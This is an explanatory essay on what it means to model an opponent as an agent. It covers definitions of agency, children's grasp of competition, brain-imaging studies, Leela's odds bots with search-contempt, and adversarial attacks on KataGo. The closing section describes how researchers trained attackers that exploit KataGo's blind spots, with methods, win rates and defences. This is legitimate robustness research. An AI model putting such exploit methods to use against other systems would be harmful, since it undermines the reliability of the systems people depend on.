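Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach "only considers what the system actually does". A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as any plug, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. On their definition, an agent is a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects.

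In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it tries to go right and 30% if it tries to go left. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. If we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, it should also try to go left, in order to slide right. A mechanical toy that always tries to go right would behave like the mouse in the original set-up but not in the other two.

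Kenton and colleagues develop this into a procedure that identifies decisions and goals from experiments, and prove that it gives correct answers under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond in the best possible way, which no human chess player does. The answers also depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

To tell the planner and the table apart, we have to change something. Suppose the players agree that stalemate, normally a draw, will count as a win for the side that delivers it. The planner will play some endgames differently, while the table will give the same moves as before. The table's author could add a second set of entries for the new rule, but would need another set for every further change.

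These definitions concern whether the controller is an agent, not whether a program represents it as one. Someone who plays a script online, believing it is a retired schoolteacher, represents an agent where there is none. If the schoolteacher plays Stockfish, there is an agent, but Stockfish's search does not represent her as one. To apply Kenton and colleagues' idea to a program's opponent model, we have to change the circumstances in the model and see whether the predicted replies change as we would expect, given the aims and knowledge the model attributes to the opponent.

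Suppose a program sets *p* at 0.70 when the opponent has plenty of time and at 0.30 when the opponent has ten seconds left. B is worth 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so the program plays A in the first and B in the second. It could do this with two numbers taken from game statistics. A program that instead worked out *p* from what a player can calculate in the time available could predict, without statistics for either case, that the same player with ten seconds left will still see a one-move refutation but will miss one that takes five moves.

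### Five conditions

A program has another agent in its model, in the sense needed here, if its representation of the other side is:

- separate from itself, so that its predictions of the other side's moves can change without a change in how it chooses its own;
- aimed, so that the predicted moves serve a purpose and a different purpose would lead to different moves;
- limited, with a place for what the other side can see, know or work out;
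- responsive, so that the predictions change when the other side's circumstances do;
- tied to a controller that persists from move to move, so that a mistake on move 12 is evidence about move 20.

Papers disagree about how controversial definitions of agents are. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls them "not particularly controversial" and offers a weak definition that includes bacteria and accepts any goal. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds a lack of consensus since the term's early days. It cites Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 distinction between a weak notion of agency, which involves perception, timely responses and goal-directed behaviour, and a stronger one, which adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Both notions include aims, so having aims is the safest of the five conditions.

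The condition on limits is more doubtful, since a player who knew everything about chess would still be an agent. It should therefore require only that the model represent what the player knows, even if that knowledge is complete. The separateness condition needs a similar qualification. An engine playing a copy of itself would be right to predict that its opponent will choose the move it would choose in the same position, so its model only has to allow the two sides to differ. Anyone who counts the thin rational opponent of minimax as an agent will reject the separateness condition altogether.

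Researchers disagree about whether an agent must be able to adapt. Orseau and colleagues describe AlphaGo's policy network as an agent. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained network whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its moves began to have different effects. They would apply the term to the network together with the training that produced it, just as they count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers.

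*A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) includes a description in which persistence distinguishes agents from subroutines, the parts of a program that run when called and then stop. The Bayesian comparison also depends on persistence, because we can only multiply the evidence from ten replies if the same controller chose them all. However, a teacher may take over a pupil's game halfway through, and a passer-by who makes one good move and walks off is still an agent while making it. Persistence is therefore better understood as a condition for representing an opponent over a whole game than as part of what makes something an agent.

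## What does a person grasp in knowing that someone is playing against them?

A chess player knows that the person opposite has agreed to play against her and that he sees her as his opponent too. This is more than knowing that he has aims and limited knowledge, since a hunter who thinks a deer has both is not playing a game with it.

### Games, puzzles and analysis

Suppose a club player looks at a position with White to move and finds a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate. She might find it during a tournament game, in a newspaper puzzle, or while going over a game that ended last week. The legal moves, the best move, and the black replies she has to calculate are the same in each case.

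In the puzzle, nobody is playing Black. The player has solved it once she has an answer to every reply, and she doesn't have to wait for any of them to be played. In analysis, she moves for both sides, takes moves back and drops a line when it stops being interesting. In the tournament game, she makes one move, can't take it back, and then has to wait because somebody else chooses the next move.

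An opponent can also do things that are not moves, such as resign or offer a draw, which ends the game only if the other player accepts. Even straightening a piece involves the other player. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine (2014), in *Strategy and Sociability*, notes that a player who wants to touch a piece without moving it must first announce "J'adoube" or "Adjust". Someone who offered a draw while solving a newspaper chess puzzle would not have understood that there was no opponent to accept it, even if she played chess well.

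### Competing by agreement

Schmidt, Hardecker and Tomasello (2016), in *Preschoolers understand the normativity of cooperatively structured competition*, describe a game like chess as competition that rests on cooperation. The players cooperate by keeping to rules they both accept. Following the philosophers John Rawls and John Searle, they call these rules *constitutive* because the rules make the activity possible. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, attacking a king that has no escape counts as winning, but only in a game of chess.

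A player who only wanted to see the black king trapped could arrange the pieces that way. Chess players instead follow rules that make trapping the king slower and much less certain, because they want a game. Schmidt and colleagues therefore treat the rules as a means to competing rather than an end in themselves.

Keeping to the rules is not enough, however. Schmidt and colleagues borrow the word *trifler* from the philosopher Bernard Suits for someone who makes only legal moves but intends to lose. His opponent can fairly complain that he has spoiled the game. To explain why, they draw on work by Searle and Michael Bratman on shared intentions. Two people who sit down to play have a joint intention "to compete in a cooperatively regulated way", and each player's aim of winning follows from it. A player therefore wants her opponent to try to win, although she doesn't want him to succeed.

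Players in real games don't always try to win. One who needs only a draw to win a tournament may play for the draw, and a father may lose on purpose to keep his daughter interested. The first case suggests a looser condition, that each player is after some result that the other is trying to prevent. The father doesn't meet even this condition. His daughter is wrong about his aim, but she is right that he is choosing moves in a game with her. So a person can know that they have an opponent while being seriously wrong about what that opponent is trying to do.

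### Players and features of a game

The game designer Frank Lantz asks whether Bowser is playing *Super Mario Bros*. Bowser is the monster who blocks the way of Mario, the character the human player controls. Lantz thinks the answer is obviously no, because *Super Mario* is a game for one player and Bowser is a set of its rules drawn to look like an opponent. He compares the question to asking whether the net is playing tennis.

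His next case, from the strategy game *StarCraft 2*, is harder. Emperor Mengsk commands the enemy forces in some story missions. A user can also select "Play vs AI" from a menu and fight a battle outside the story. Lantz finds it natural to say that the AI is playing *StarCraft* and Mengsk isn't. He then imagines that the two run on exactly the same code, although as far as he knows they don't. The user would face the same enemy in either case, and only the menu button would differ.

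Lantz makes more progress with blackjack, where the casino's dealer has to follow a fixed procedure, which includes taking no more cards once she reaches 17. If she took another card, the customers could stop the game and demand a correction, just as tennis players would if the wind blew down the net, whereas a customer who takes a foolish card has only played badly. Lantz concludes that the dealer is a way of carrying out the rules. He is more willing to call the casino a player, because it chooses to offer the game, picks its own strategy, notices the results and can stop when it wants to.

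The same test applies to the knight sacrifice. If a puzzle website answered it with a legal but pointless move not in the solution, the player would report a fault. If her tournament opponent made the same move, she would be pleased. This difference doesn't depend on whether an agent chose the reply. Even if an employee of the website were sending the black moves by hand, with aims and limited knowledge like anyone else, he would be working through a solution for her, and she would be wrong to think he was playing against her.

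Lantz considers a small child to be playing even if the child barely understands the rules. What the child has understood matters on Schmidt and colleagues' account, and psychologists have tried to find out what that is.

### When children understand an opponent

Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013), in *Competition as rational action*, tested 71 kindergarten children between three and five years old. The children heard two *false-belief* stories, a standard test of whether a child understands that people act on what they believe. The University of Warwick's press release about the study, *Will to win forms at four years old*, describes the classic version. A boy puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out to play, and somebody moves it to a cupboard. Children under four tend to predict that he will look in the cupboard, where the chocolate is, while older children tend to predict that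 he will look in the drawer, where he thinks it is.

The same children played a dice game, which Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) describe in *The practical other*. Three children took turns to throw dice and put beads on their own stands, and the first to fill a stand won. They could take the beads from a common supply or *poach* them from another player. Children who passed the false-belief test poached about two and a half times as often as the others. Priewasser and colleagues found that the connection held after they controlled for age, verbal intelligence, working memory and the ability to inhibit a response. According to the press release, children who failed the test didn't retaliate even when others poached from them.

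Perner and colleagues explain this by how young children make sense of actions. They ask what it would be good to do in the situation and expect people to do it. This works well until two people want incompatible things. If a child thinks it is good for her stand to fill up, she can't see how emptying it could also be good, so another child's poaching makes no sense to her. To understand it, she has to see that an outcome can be desirable from the other child's point of view and undesirable from her own. A chess player likewise needs to understand that checkmate can be desirable for one player and undesirable for the other.

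Poaching alone would be poor evidence of this understanding. A player who takes two beads from the common supply gains two on a rival, but she gains four if she takes them from the rival's stand. A program that maximised its lead over that rival would therefore poach whenever it could, without representing what anyone finds desirable. In children, the evidence is the connection between poaching and performance on the false-belief test, though this doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

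The amount of poaching may also depend on how the researchers set up the game. Schmidt and colleagues used a similar game with 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds, each playing against a puppet. Beforehand, the child and the puppet practised taking disks from each other's towers in a cooperative game, in case the children were reluctant to take things from others. In the first part of the competitive game, the three-year-olds took 32% of their disks from the puppet's tower and the five-year-olds took 44%. In a later part, they took 48% and 56%. Neither difference between the age groups was statistically significant.

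The main part of this experiment tested a case closer to the trifler. The player with the taller tower would win some stickers, and Max had said he wanted them. On some turns he played to win, moving two disks from the child's tower to his own. On others he helped the child, moving two disks from a common tower to the child's. A child who cared only about the stickers had good reason to keep quiet about this help.

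When Max followed the rules but helped the child, a quarter of the three-year-olds and a third of the five-year-olds objected on his behalf, with remarks such as "You should put it on your tower!" When he played to win, only one of the 48 children did. In another condition, Max helped the child and cheated by taking two disks after rolling a one. Eleven of the 24 five-year-olds still objected on his behalf, but only two of the three-year-olds did. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that five-year-olds understand both the rules and the expectation that an opponent will try to win, while three-year-olds have difficulty considering both together.

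The result is suggestive, but many children never protested, and each child saw each kind of turn only once. The experimenter had also told the children that Max would try to make his tower higher than theirs on his turn. A child who told Max to use his own tower may have been correcting a puppet who had misunderstood the instructions, as the children had been able to do earlier when he held a pencil upside down. Even so, the children who protested kept track of what the other player was supposed to be trying to do, even though protesting put them at some disadvantage.

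Young children seem to reason better about other minds in cooperation than in competition. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, found that young preschool children were better at planting false beliefs in others when cooperating than when competing. Keleş (2026), in *Competition in Early Childhood*, a review of 56 studies, cites an experiment in which a short cooperative activity improved four-year-olds' reasoning about other people's desires but a short competitive one didn't. A child who does badly against an opponent may therefore understand more about other people than their play shows.

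### The same play under different labels

With adults, researchers can keep the play the same and change only what the subjects believe they are playing against. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) reviews several such experiments. In one, by Gallagher and colleagues (2002), volunteers in a brain scanner played rock–paper–scissors, believing that their opponent was sometimes a person and sometimes a computer that followed simple rules. During the key part of the experiment, the opponent's moves were in fact random in both cases. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is often active when people think about mental states, was more active when the volunteers believed they were playing a person.

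Afterwards, all the volunteers said that playing the person had felt distinctly different from playing the computer. They described the person as a rational agent with beliefs, intentions and desires, and the computer as something that behaved according to a prior design. The volunteers had felt under much more time pressure against the computer, so the difference was not simply that the person seemed harder to beat.

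Krach, Blümel and colleagues (2009), in *Are women better mindreaders?*, had 12 men and 12 women play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player secretly chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each received 10 points. If only one did, the other received 20 and the cooperator nothing. If neither did, both received nothing. The researchers told the subjects they were playing a person or a computer, but the opponent's moves followed random sequences in both conditions. Brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were active in both, but activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was stronger when the subjects believed they were playing a person. Two subjects realized they had been deceived, and the researchers left them out of the brain analysis.

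These experiments have a weakness that Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020) set out to remove in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*. The person in such studies is usually a thinking opponent, while the computer follows rules or moves at random. A difference in brain activity could therefore come from playing a human being or from playing something that thinks. Abu-Akel and colleagues told 24 students that they would face four opponents at rock–paper–scissors:

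- a professional player of the game;
- a person who followed a script;
- an intelligent program that could analyse the student's strategy;
- a program that followed a script.

All the moves actually came from one program that chose at random. The four conditions differed slightly, because the supposed people failed to respond 3% of the time, which made them more convincing.

Believing that the opponent was thinking, rather than following a script, increased activity in a network of regions on both sides of the brain. Much of this network was also active when the students read stories about false beliefs. Believing that the opponent was human increased activity in only two regions, both associated with thinking about minds. The students apparently treated an opponent as having a mind mainly because they thought it was responding to them, and they could treat a program this way too. Abu-Akel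 and colleagues suggest that people are also inclined to think about the mental states of any human opponent, even one who is only following a script.

The evidence from brain activity is indirect. Krach and colleagues note that other studies link the same prefrontal area to uncertainty, planning and self-monitoring, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is thinking about another mind. In Gallagher's experiment, though, what the volunteers said afterwards supports the interpretation that they were.

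None of these experiments shows that belief in an opponent improves play. Against random moves in rock–paper–scissors, every strategy wins, draws and loses a third of the time each on average, so a student could not expect to do better by thinking about the professional's intentions. Abu-Akel and colleagues found no significant difference in winning between the four conditions, as one would expect with random moves.

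Strategy mattered in the prisoner's dilemma: against a partner who cooperates at random half the time, a player who never cooperates averages 10 points a round, and one who always cooperates averages 5. But whether players were told that their partner was a computer or a person made no reliable difference to their scores. The men averaged 803 points against the supposed computer and 775 against the supposed person, and the women averaged 769 and 808. Insight into the partner's mind could not have raised these scores, because the partner's moves were random. Testing whether such insight helps would require an opponent whose choices depend on what he thinks the player will do.

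Frith and Singer find a larger effect on behaviour in games about dividing money. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the *dictator game*, the second player has to accept. Offers in the dictator game are typically about 20% of the sum, roughly half of what people offer in the ultimatum game. Frith and Singer take this as evidence that the first player considers how the offer will look to the second. Most people probably do this, but a player could also make good offers by consulting a table of how often people refuse each amount.

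### How chess players imagine an opponent

Chess has little in common with rock–paper–scissors or the prisoner's dilemma, because a chess player can learn a great deal about which moves are good from the position itself. From 2006 to 2010, Fine watched chess in schools, clubs, parks and tournaments, and interviewed about fifty players. He found that they constantly imagine how their opponents will respond. The grandmaster David Bronstein called live chess "thinking for two".

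Players take the opponent's side into account in more than one way. A college player told Fine that before moving he would switch himself over to the other side and ask, "Would I play this move in their position?" He judges the other side's options by his own understanding of chess, much as a minimax program scores both sides' moves with its own evaluation function.

Another strong player assumed that his opponent would download his past games to look for strengths and weaknesses, and he tried to imagine what the opponent would conclude. He was forming a belief about his opponent's beliefs about him, which he could use. Fine describes players who prepare an unfamiliar opening for an important match so that their earlier games will mislead anyone who has studied them. This works only against an opponent who has expectations about how they will play.

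Players also use information that isn't on the board. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand said that he listens to whether his opponent is breathing deeply or shallowly, because it shows how agitated the opponent is. An international master whom Fine calls Jeremy once arrived half an hour late for a game because he had been studying his opponent's previous games. He added that arriving late also showed the opponent that he had been preparing.

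Fine's evidence is largely what players say about themselves, and it can't show how much their ideas about an opponent affect their moves. A remark by the college player suggests that the effect is sometimes small. He said that he usually looked three or four moves ahead, but could occasionally look as many as fifteen ahead when the other side's replies were obvious. He therefore calculated furthest in the positions where he least needed to know who he was playing, because almost any competent opponent would make the same moves.

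### Absorbed in the position

Strong players often find a move without much calculation. The world champion José Raúl Capablanca supposedly told a weaker player, "You figure it out, I know it." Fine describes experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which elite players reproduced 93% of a chess position from memory and average players 51%. When William Chase and Herbert Simon later used random arrangements of pieces, the masters lost their advantage. Experienced players recognise familiar patterns, which can suggest a move whether the position comes from a game, a puzzle or a book.

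Players can also become so absorbed that they seem to forget everything else. A chess master told the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi that in an exciting game, "the world seems to be cut off from me". If he is thinking only about the pieces, he may not be representing an opponent.

A person may represent someone else's task without noticing. Frith and Singer describe an experiment by Sebanz and colleagues in which subjects saw a finger wearing a red or green ring and had to press the left button if the ring was red. The finger also pointed left or right, which was irrelevant to the task. When a subject did this alone, the pointing made no difference. When a second person sat alongside and pressed the right button for green rings, the subject responded more slowly if the finger pointed right. Her own task had not changed, but she now seemed to be representing her neighbour's task as well,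 even though this only slowed her down. The effect disappeared when the researchers used a wooden hand.

The experiment shows that people can represent what another person is doing without intending to. But pressing buttons next to someone is very different from playing a tournament game, so the result doesn't show that an absorbed chess player represents his opponent's actions this way on every move. More likely, his knowledge of the opponent stays available while he isn't using it, like his knowledge of his own address. Fine observes that absorption comes in spells, and that between them players stroll about, eat or watch other games. If the opponent stops the clock and holds out a hand, the absorbed player understands that he has won without first having to work out that somebody is there.

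A person may choose excellent moves for part of a game without thinking of an opponent. But suppose an arbiter told him afterward that nobody had been playing Black, and that a hidden assistant had been relaying moves from a random generator. His own moves would be just as good, but he would still feel cheated out of a game.

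## Do programs built to beat weaker players model those players?

A chess program that starts without its queen can't win or even draw unless its opponent makes mistakes, so it needs some way to predict where a weaker player will go wrong. The Leela odds bots, which volunteers built from the Lc0 engine, play on the chess website Lichess. Each bot gives *odds*, meaning that it starts without a knight, a rook, a queen or some combination of pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the bots had played more than a million games by December 2025.

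Leela's odds bots do well even against elite players. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by Larry Kaufman, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast-chess players in the world. Nakamura drew with the queen-odds bot in bullet chess, where a game lasts a couple of minutes. In blitz, which is slightly slower, he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on his home computers and tunes their settings.

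The developers first gave the engine a figure for how much weaker its opponent would be. They later trained networks on handicap games, and in 2025 they changed the search.

### A rating gap

To use contempt, a user enters a rating for the engine and how many points higher it is than the opponent's. Lc0 then rescales its estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing to fit those numbers.

Suppose that, between equal players, a quiet move leads to a win 5% of the time, a draw 90% and a loss 5%, while a sharp move leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 35% and a loss 35%. The expected scores are 0.50 and 0.475, so the engine plays the quiet move. If the engine is rated much higher than its opponent, the estimates might change to 6%, 90% and 4% for the quiet move and 46%, 33% and 21% for the sharp one, because a sharp position gives the stronger player more chances to win. The expected scores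 are then 0.51 for the quiet move and 0.625 for the sharp one, so the engine plays the sharp move.

The first knight-odds bot used a rating of 3300 for itself and 2800 for every opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.95 in a game without a handicap. The bot accepted challenges from players of any rating and treated beginners and grandmasters alike.

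Contempt doesn't predict particular mistakes. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, it leaves the network's move probabilities unchanged. The search also keeps its full strength and still finds combinations that players of the stated ratings would miss. The supposed 2800 player in the search tree therefore finds whatever the engine finds, and contempt only raises the engine's estimate of its own final result. A single rating also can't distinguish an opponent who is weak in endgames from one who is weak in tactics.

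The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who used the contempt setting to look for opening ideas, notes that it makes the engine play more wildly against a weaker opponent. Whether that is wise depends on the strengths of both players. A user facing someone 400 points stronger can instead enter −400 to look for solid lines. One of Sadler's readers lowered the engine's own rating to 1800 or 2200 while keeping the rating gap the same, and the engine moved its king to the middle of the board in the opening. Sadler replied that low ratings could cause problems, some of which he expected the next release to fix.

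Contempt was enough when the program started without a knight, but it was less reliable for larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were missing, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate some positions as though the bishops were still there, and failed to account for the pawn weaknesses that their absence created. No assumption about the opponent could correct this, because the error was in the network's evaluation of its own side.

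### Networks trained on one-sided games

The developers responded by training networks on handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which learned from knight-odds games between Lc0 with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. The network won 14 games, drew two and lost two in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. Komodo Dragon, another engine, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

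Training each network takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The developers keep this number manageable by starting from a strong existing network. The human-like opponents at first included the Maia networks, and some of the team later made their own.

In the same discussion, Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explains that one colour always belongs to the odds-giver and the other to the human-like network. In ordinary self-play, a network learns one way of playing for both colours. Here it learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other. When the search reaches a position with the human side to move, the network can give a high probability to a natural-looking mistake that it would never recommend for the odds-giver.

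This is an opponent model, but its predictions depend on the colour of the pieces. If Stockfish played the human side, the network would still predict human-like moves.

The network learns about people indirectly, by training against networks that imitate them, so it may learn to exploit mistakes that only the imitations make. Kaufman also tests new versions mainly against human-like networks, so a gain in testing doesn't guarantee a gain against people. When the queen-odds bot received a larger network in December 2025, he measured a gain of about 50 Elo points against other bots, which early games against people seemed to confirm.

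### Search-contempt

A network that predicts human mistakes is of limited use if the search then corrects them. Lc0 builds its tree in *visits*, each of which follows one line of moves from the current position and adds a new position at the end. As visits accumulate, the network's initial move probabilities count for less and the results found so far count for more. Suppose the network gives the human a 10% chance of playing a refutation. After several thousand visits, the refutation has scored so well that the search sends most further visits to it. The search then evaluates the position as if the human would play the refutation almost every time.

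Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed to stop this process for one side only. The present position has depth 0, the positions after the program's possible moves have depth 1, and so on. The program is therefore to move at even depths and its opponent at odd depths. Let *N* be a limit on the number of visits, and let *n*(*a*) be the number of visits that a reply *a* has received when the total for its position reaches *N*. The rule is:

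- at even depths, search in the ordinary way throughout;
- at odd depths, search in the ordinary way for the first *N* visits, then choose reply *a* on each further visit with probability *n*(*a*)/*N*.

After *N* visits, each reply's probability stays the same, however good or bad the reply turns out to be. If *N* is 10 and the refutation of move B receives three of those visits, the refutation's probability stays at 0.30, and B's value stays at 0.62 instead of falling as the search goes on. The program keeps searching for its own best answer to every reply, and these answers can improve for as long as the search runs.

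Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, the bot did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800, although it evaluated the positions more accurately. As the search finds more refutations, it predicts that the opponent will find them too. The bot then rejects traps that the opponent would have fallen into and plays more like a normal engine, which works badly when it is missing a queen. Before search-contempt, the bots therefore stopped searching early, at about 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. With search-contempt, the program could benefit from a longer search without predicting that the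 opponent would find everything it had found.

The table comes from one author's preprint, which identifies neither the opponent nor the number of games. The method also does not update its model of the opponent, so a fixed opponent is the most favourable test. Joshi adds that the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online after adopting the method. Kaufman also calls the gain major, but neither describes a controlled comparison.

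A game the program played against itself shows what kind of weakness the method looks for. The position was about equal, and an ordinary search preferred a safe rook move. With *N* set to 5, the program pushed a pawn instead. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the network's initial evaluation of the resulting position was 0.004, but the true value was about −0.82. The push would work only if the other side overlooked the same thing that was missing from the initial evaluation. The assumed opponent is the program itself with less time to think, and a person may overlook something different.

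According to Mcgowan, the bots now run part of each search in the ordinary way, to avoid most of the blunders that a low limit causes, and the rest with frozen probabilities. The frozen part's share grows as the search continues. Even so, he writes, "The search eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. This is because the search uses everything it has learned so far when it considers the human side's moves, including knowledge that the human lacks. Mcgowan suggests giving the human-like network a small search of its own at each of its turns, without access to the main search's results.

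### Queen for knight

Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports a public test of the bots. In March 2026, he offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. The bot played without its queen, and its opponent without one knight. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, and Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

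Titled players went on to play more than 400 games at the longer time limit before Jeffery Xiong won the prize. Xiong, a grandmaster once rated over 2700, scored 20–14 overall after a losing first day. The next best result was 25–32, by the international master Felix Xie. The bot played these games with a network that its developers had originally trained for rook odds.

These results depend heavily on how much time the players had. In the Jerusalem tournament, players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the rook-odds bot played at blitz speed. It won 18 of 31 games, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50 in blitz, the same bot's results corresponded to 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that everyone who beat the bot at rook odds in Jerusalem had a move accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.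 Players with more time came closer to that standard. The bot could benefit from its opponents having less time without any information about their clocks.

### What the bots leave out

Search-contempt represents one limit of a player well. A refutation that shows its strength at once will get many of the first *N* visits, while one that takes five moves to work will get few. The program can therefore predict that its opponent will see the quick refutation and miss the slow one. It could also account for time pressure by lowering *N*.

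Judging by their developers' remarks, the Leela odds bots didn't adjust their play to the time limit in 2025. In *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way in different time controls?*, Blass (2025) guessed that people make more simple blunders in very fast games and more positional mistakes in slower ones. Another forum member replied by quoting a YouTube comment, apparently by Kaufman, that the bot "doesn't currently consider time or the opponent". It assumes a level of play that depends only on the handicap. Kaufman then wrote in the thread that the team could train a separate network for each time limit, but the benefit wouldn't justify the work.

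Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version of the knight-odds bot, which relied on contempt alone, won 178 of 180 bullet games and drew the other two. In slower games, it performed like a grandmaster rated about 2630. The developers expected this, because extra time helps the weaker player more. Hurried opponents could have made more mistakes against the same strategy, which a spectator might misread as the bot adapting to them.

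The bot also doesn't model what its opponent wants. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players found it fairly easy to draw because the bot generally allowed a repetition of moves when it was far behind. A draw did little for anyone trying to win the prize, and a person in the bot's place would have known that such players might refuse a repetition even at some risk. The Jerusalem players received prize money for draws, and the weaker ones accepted early repetitions while the stronger ones played on. The bot gave both groups the same chances to repeat because it treats every opponent as strong enough to score 50% against it. Against the weaker players, it gave up half a point in games it would probably have won.

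None of the mechanisms the developers describe adjusts to the individual opponent during a game. The rating gap is a fixed number, the network's weights don't change, and *N* depends on the handicap and the progress of the search. Lc0's networks take the last eight positions as input, so a recent blunder could in principle affect the next few predictions. A mistake on move 12 would no longer be in that input by move 20, although its consequences might still be on the board.

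People do the learning between games. In the forum thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, one player reported reaching a good position against the queen-odds bot with seven opening moves he had prepared from earlier games. Someone replied that the bot's opening book, and perhaps its settings and network, would be changed to prevent such repetition. Xiong also found that his experience against the queen-odds bot helped him win the prize.

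Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares odds chess to rock–paper–scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but a player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should switch to paper. The odds bots are more like someone who was told before the match that people favour rock, and who plays paper however the match goes. Lichess also says that Leela "knows" people are less comfortable in unusual pawn structures. The network could act as if it knew this after learning only that its training partners lost more often from such structures.

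At every stage, people supply the assumption that the opponent is weak. The developers choose the rating gap and the human-like training partners, and Kaufman tunes the search separately for each network and handicap. The network itself learns from the training games which positions those partners misplay, but it doesn't detect that its current opponent is weak.

### Attacks on a Go program

Attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, gave Mcgowan his idea for a separate search. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program could make only legal moves, but the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position.

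A program that trains by self-play predicts the other side's moves with its own network, which is reasonable because it is playing itself. Wang and colleagues changed this part of the search when they built a program to beat the Go program KataGo. At its own turns in the tree, the attacker searched as usual. At KataGo's turns, it sampled a reply from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network. The attacker also trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

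The first attacker got KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind on points under the rules in use. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, so KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. After the researchers blocked the trick, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

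Human amateurs can beat both attackers. A program that beats a superhuman player but loses to amateurs must be exploiting something particular to that player, whereas one that beats everyone may just be good at the game. In this respect, the attacks are better evidence of a specific opponent model than any of the odds bots' results.

An incomplete model of the opponent can be enough. The usual attacker samples from KataGo's network as though KataGo never searched, although it does search in most of these games. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs KataGo's entire search at each of KataGo's turns in the attacker's search tree. This predicts KataGo as well as possible, but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

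A program that runs the victim's whole search uses the victim's aims and limits without describing either. Similarly, a chess player whose opponent had an identical twin in the next room could predict her opponent's moves very accurately by showing the twin each position and asking what he would play. If her opponent had to hurry, she could hurry the twin. She would not need to know what either man was trying to do. The twin has aims and limited knowledge, but she may represent her opponent only as a list of moves.

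The attacker also doesn't detect when its opponent is a different program. Wang and colleagues played it, without retraining, against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It kept predicting KataGo's moves and was, in their words, "continually surprised" by the replies, but its model of the opponent didn't change. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is remarkable for such a weak player.

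One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy by studying the attacker's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also used the strategy successfully against Leela Zero. He could use it against both programs because he understood what they failed to detect.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a losing game, often until one move before the ring was captured. It is trained to predict its opponent's next move because this speeds up learning, but it doesn't use these predictions in play.

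*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had begun to include ring positions in its training, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but retrained attackers beat them. One won 91% of games against a December 2023 network with a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones, though the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more. Another used a larger ring to win 56% of games against a May 2024 network that used 65,536 visits per move.

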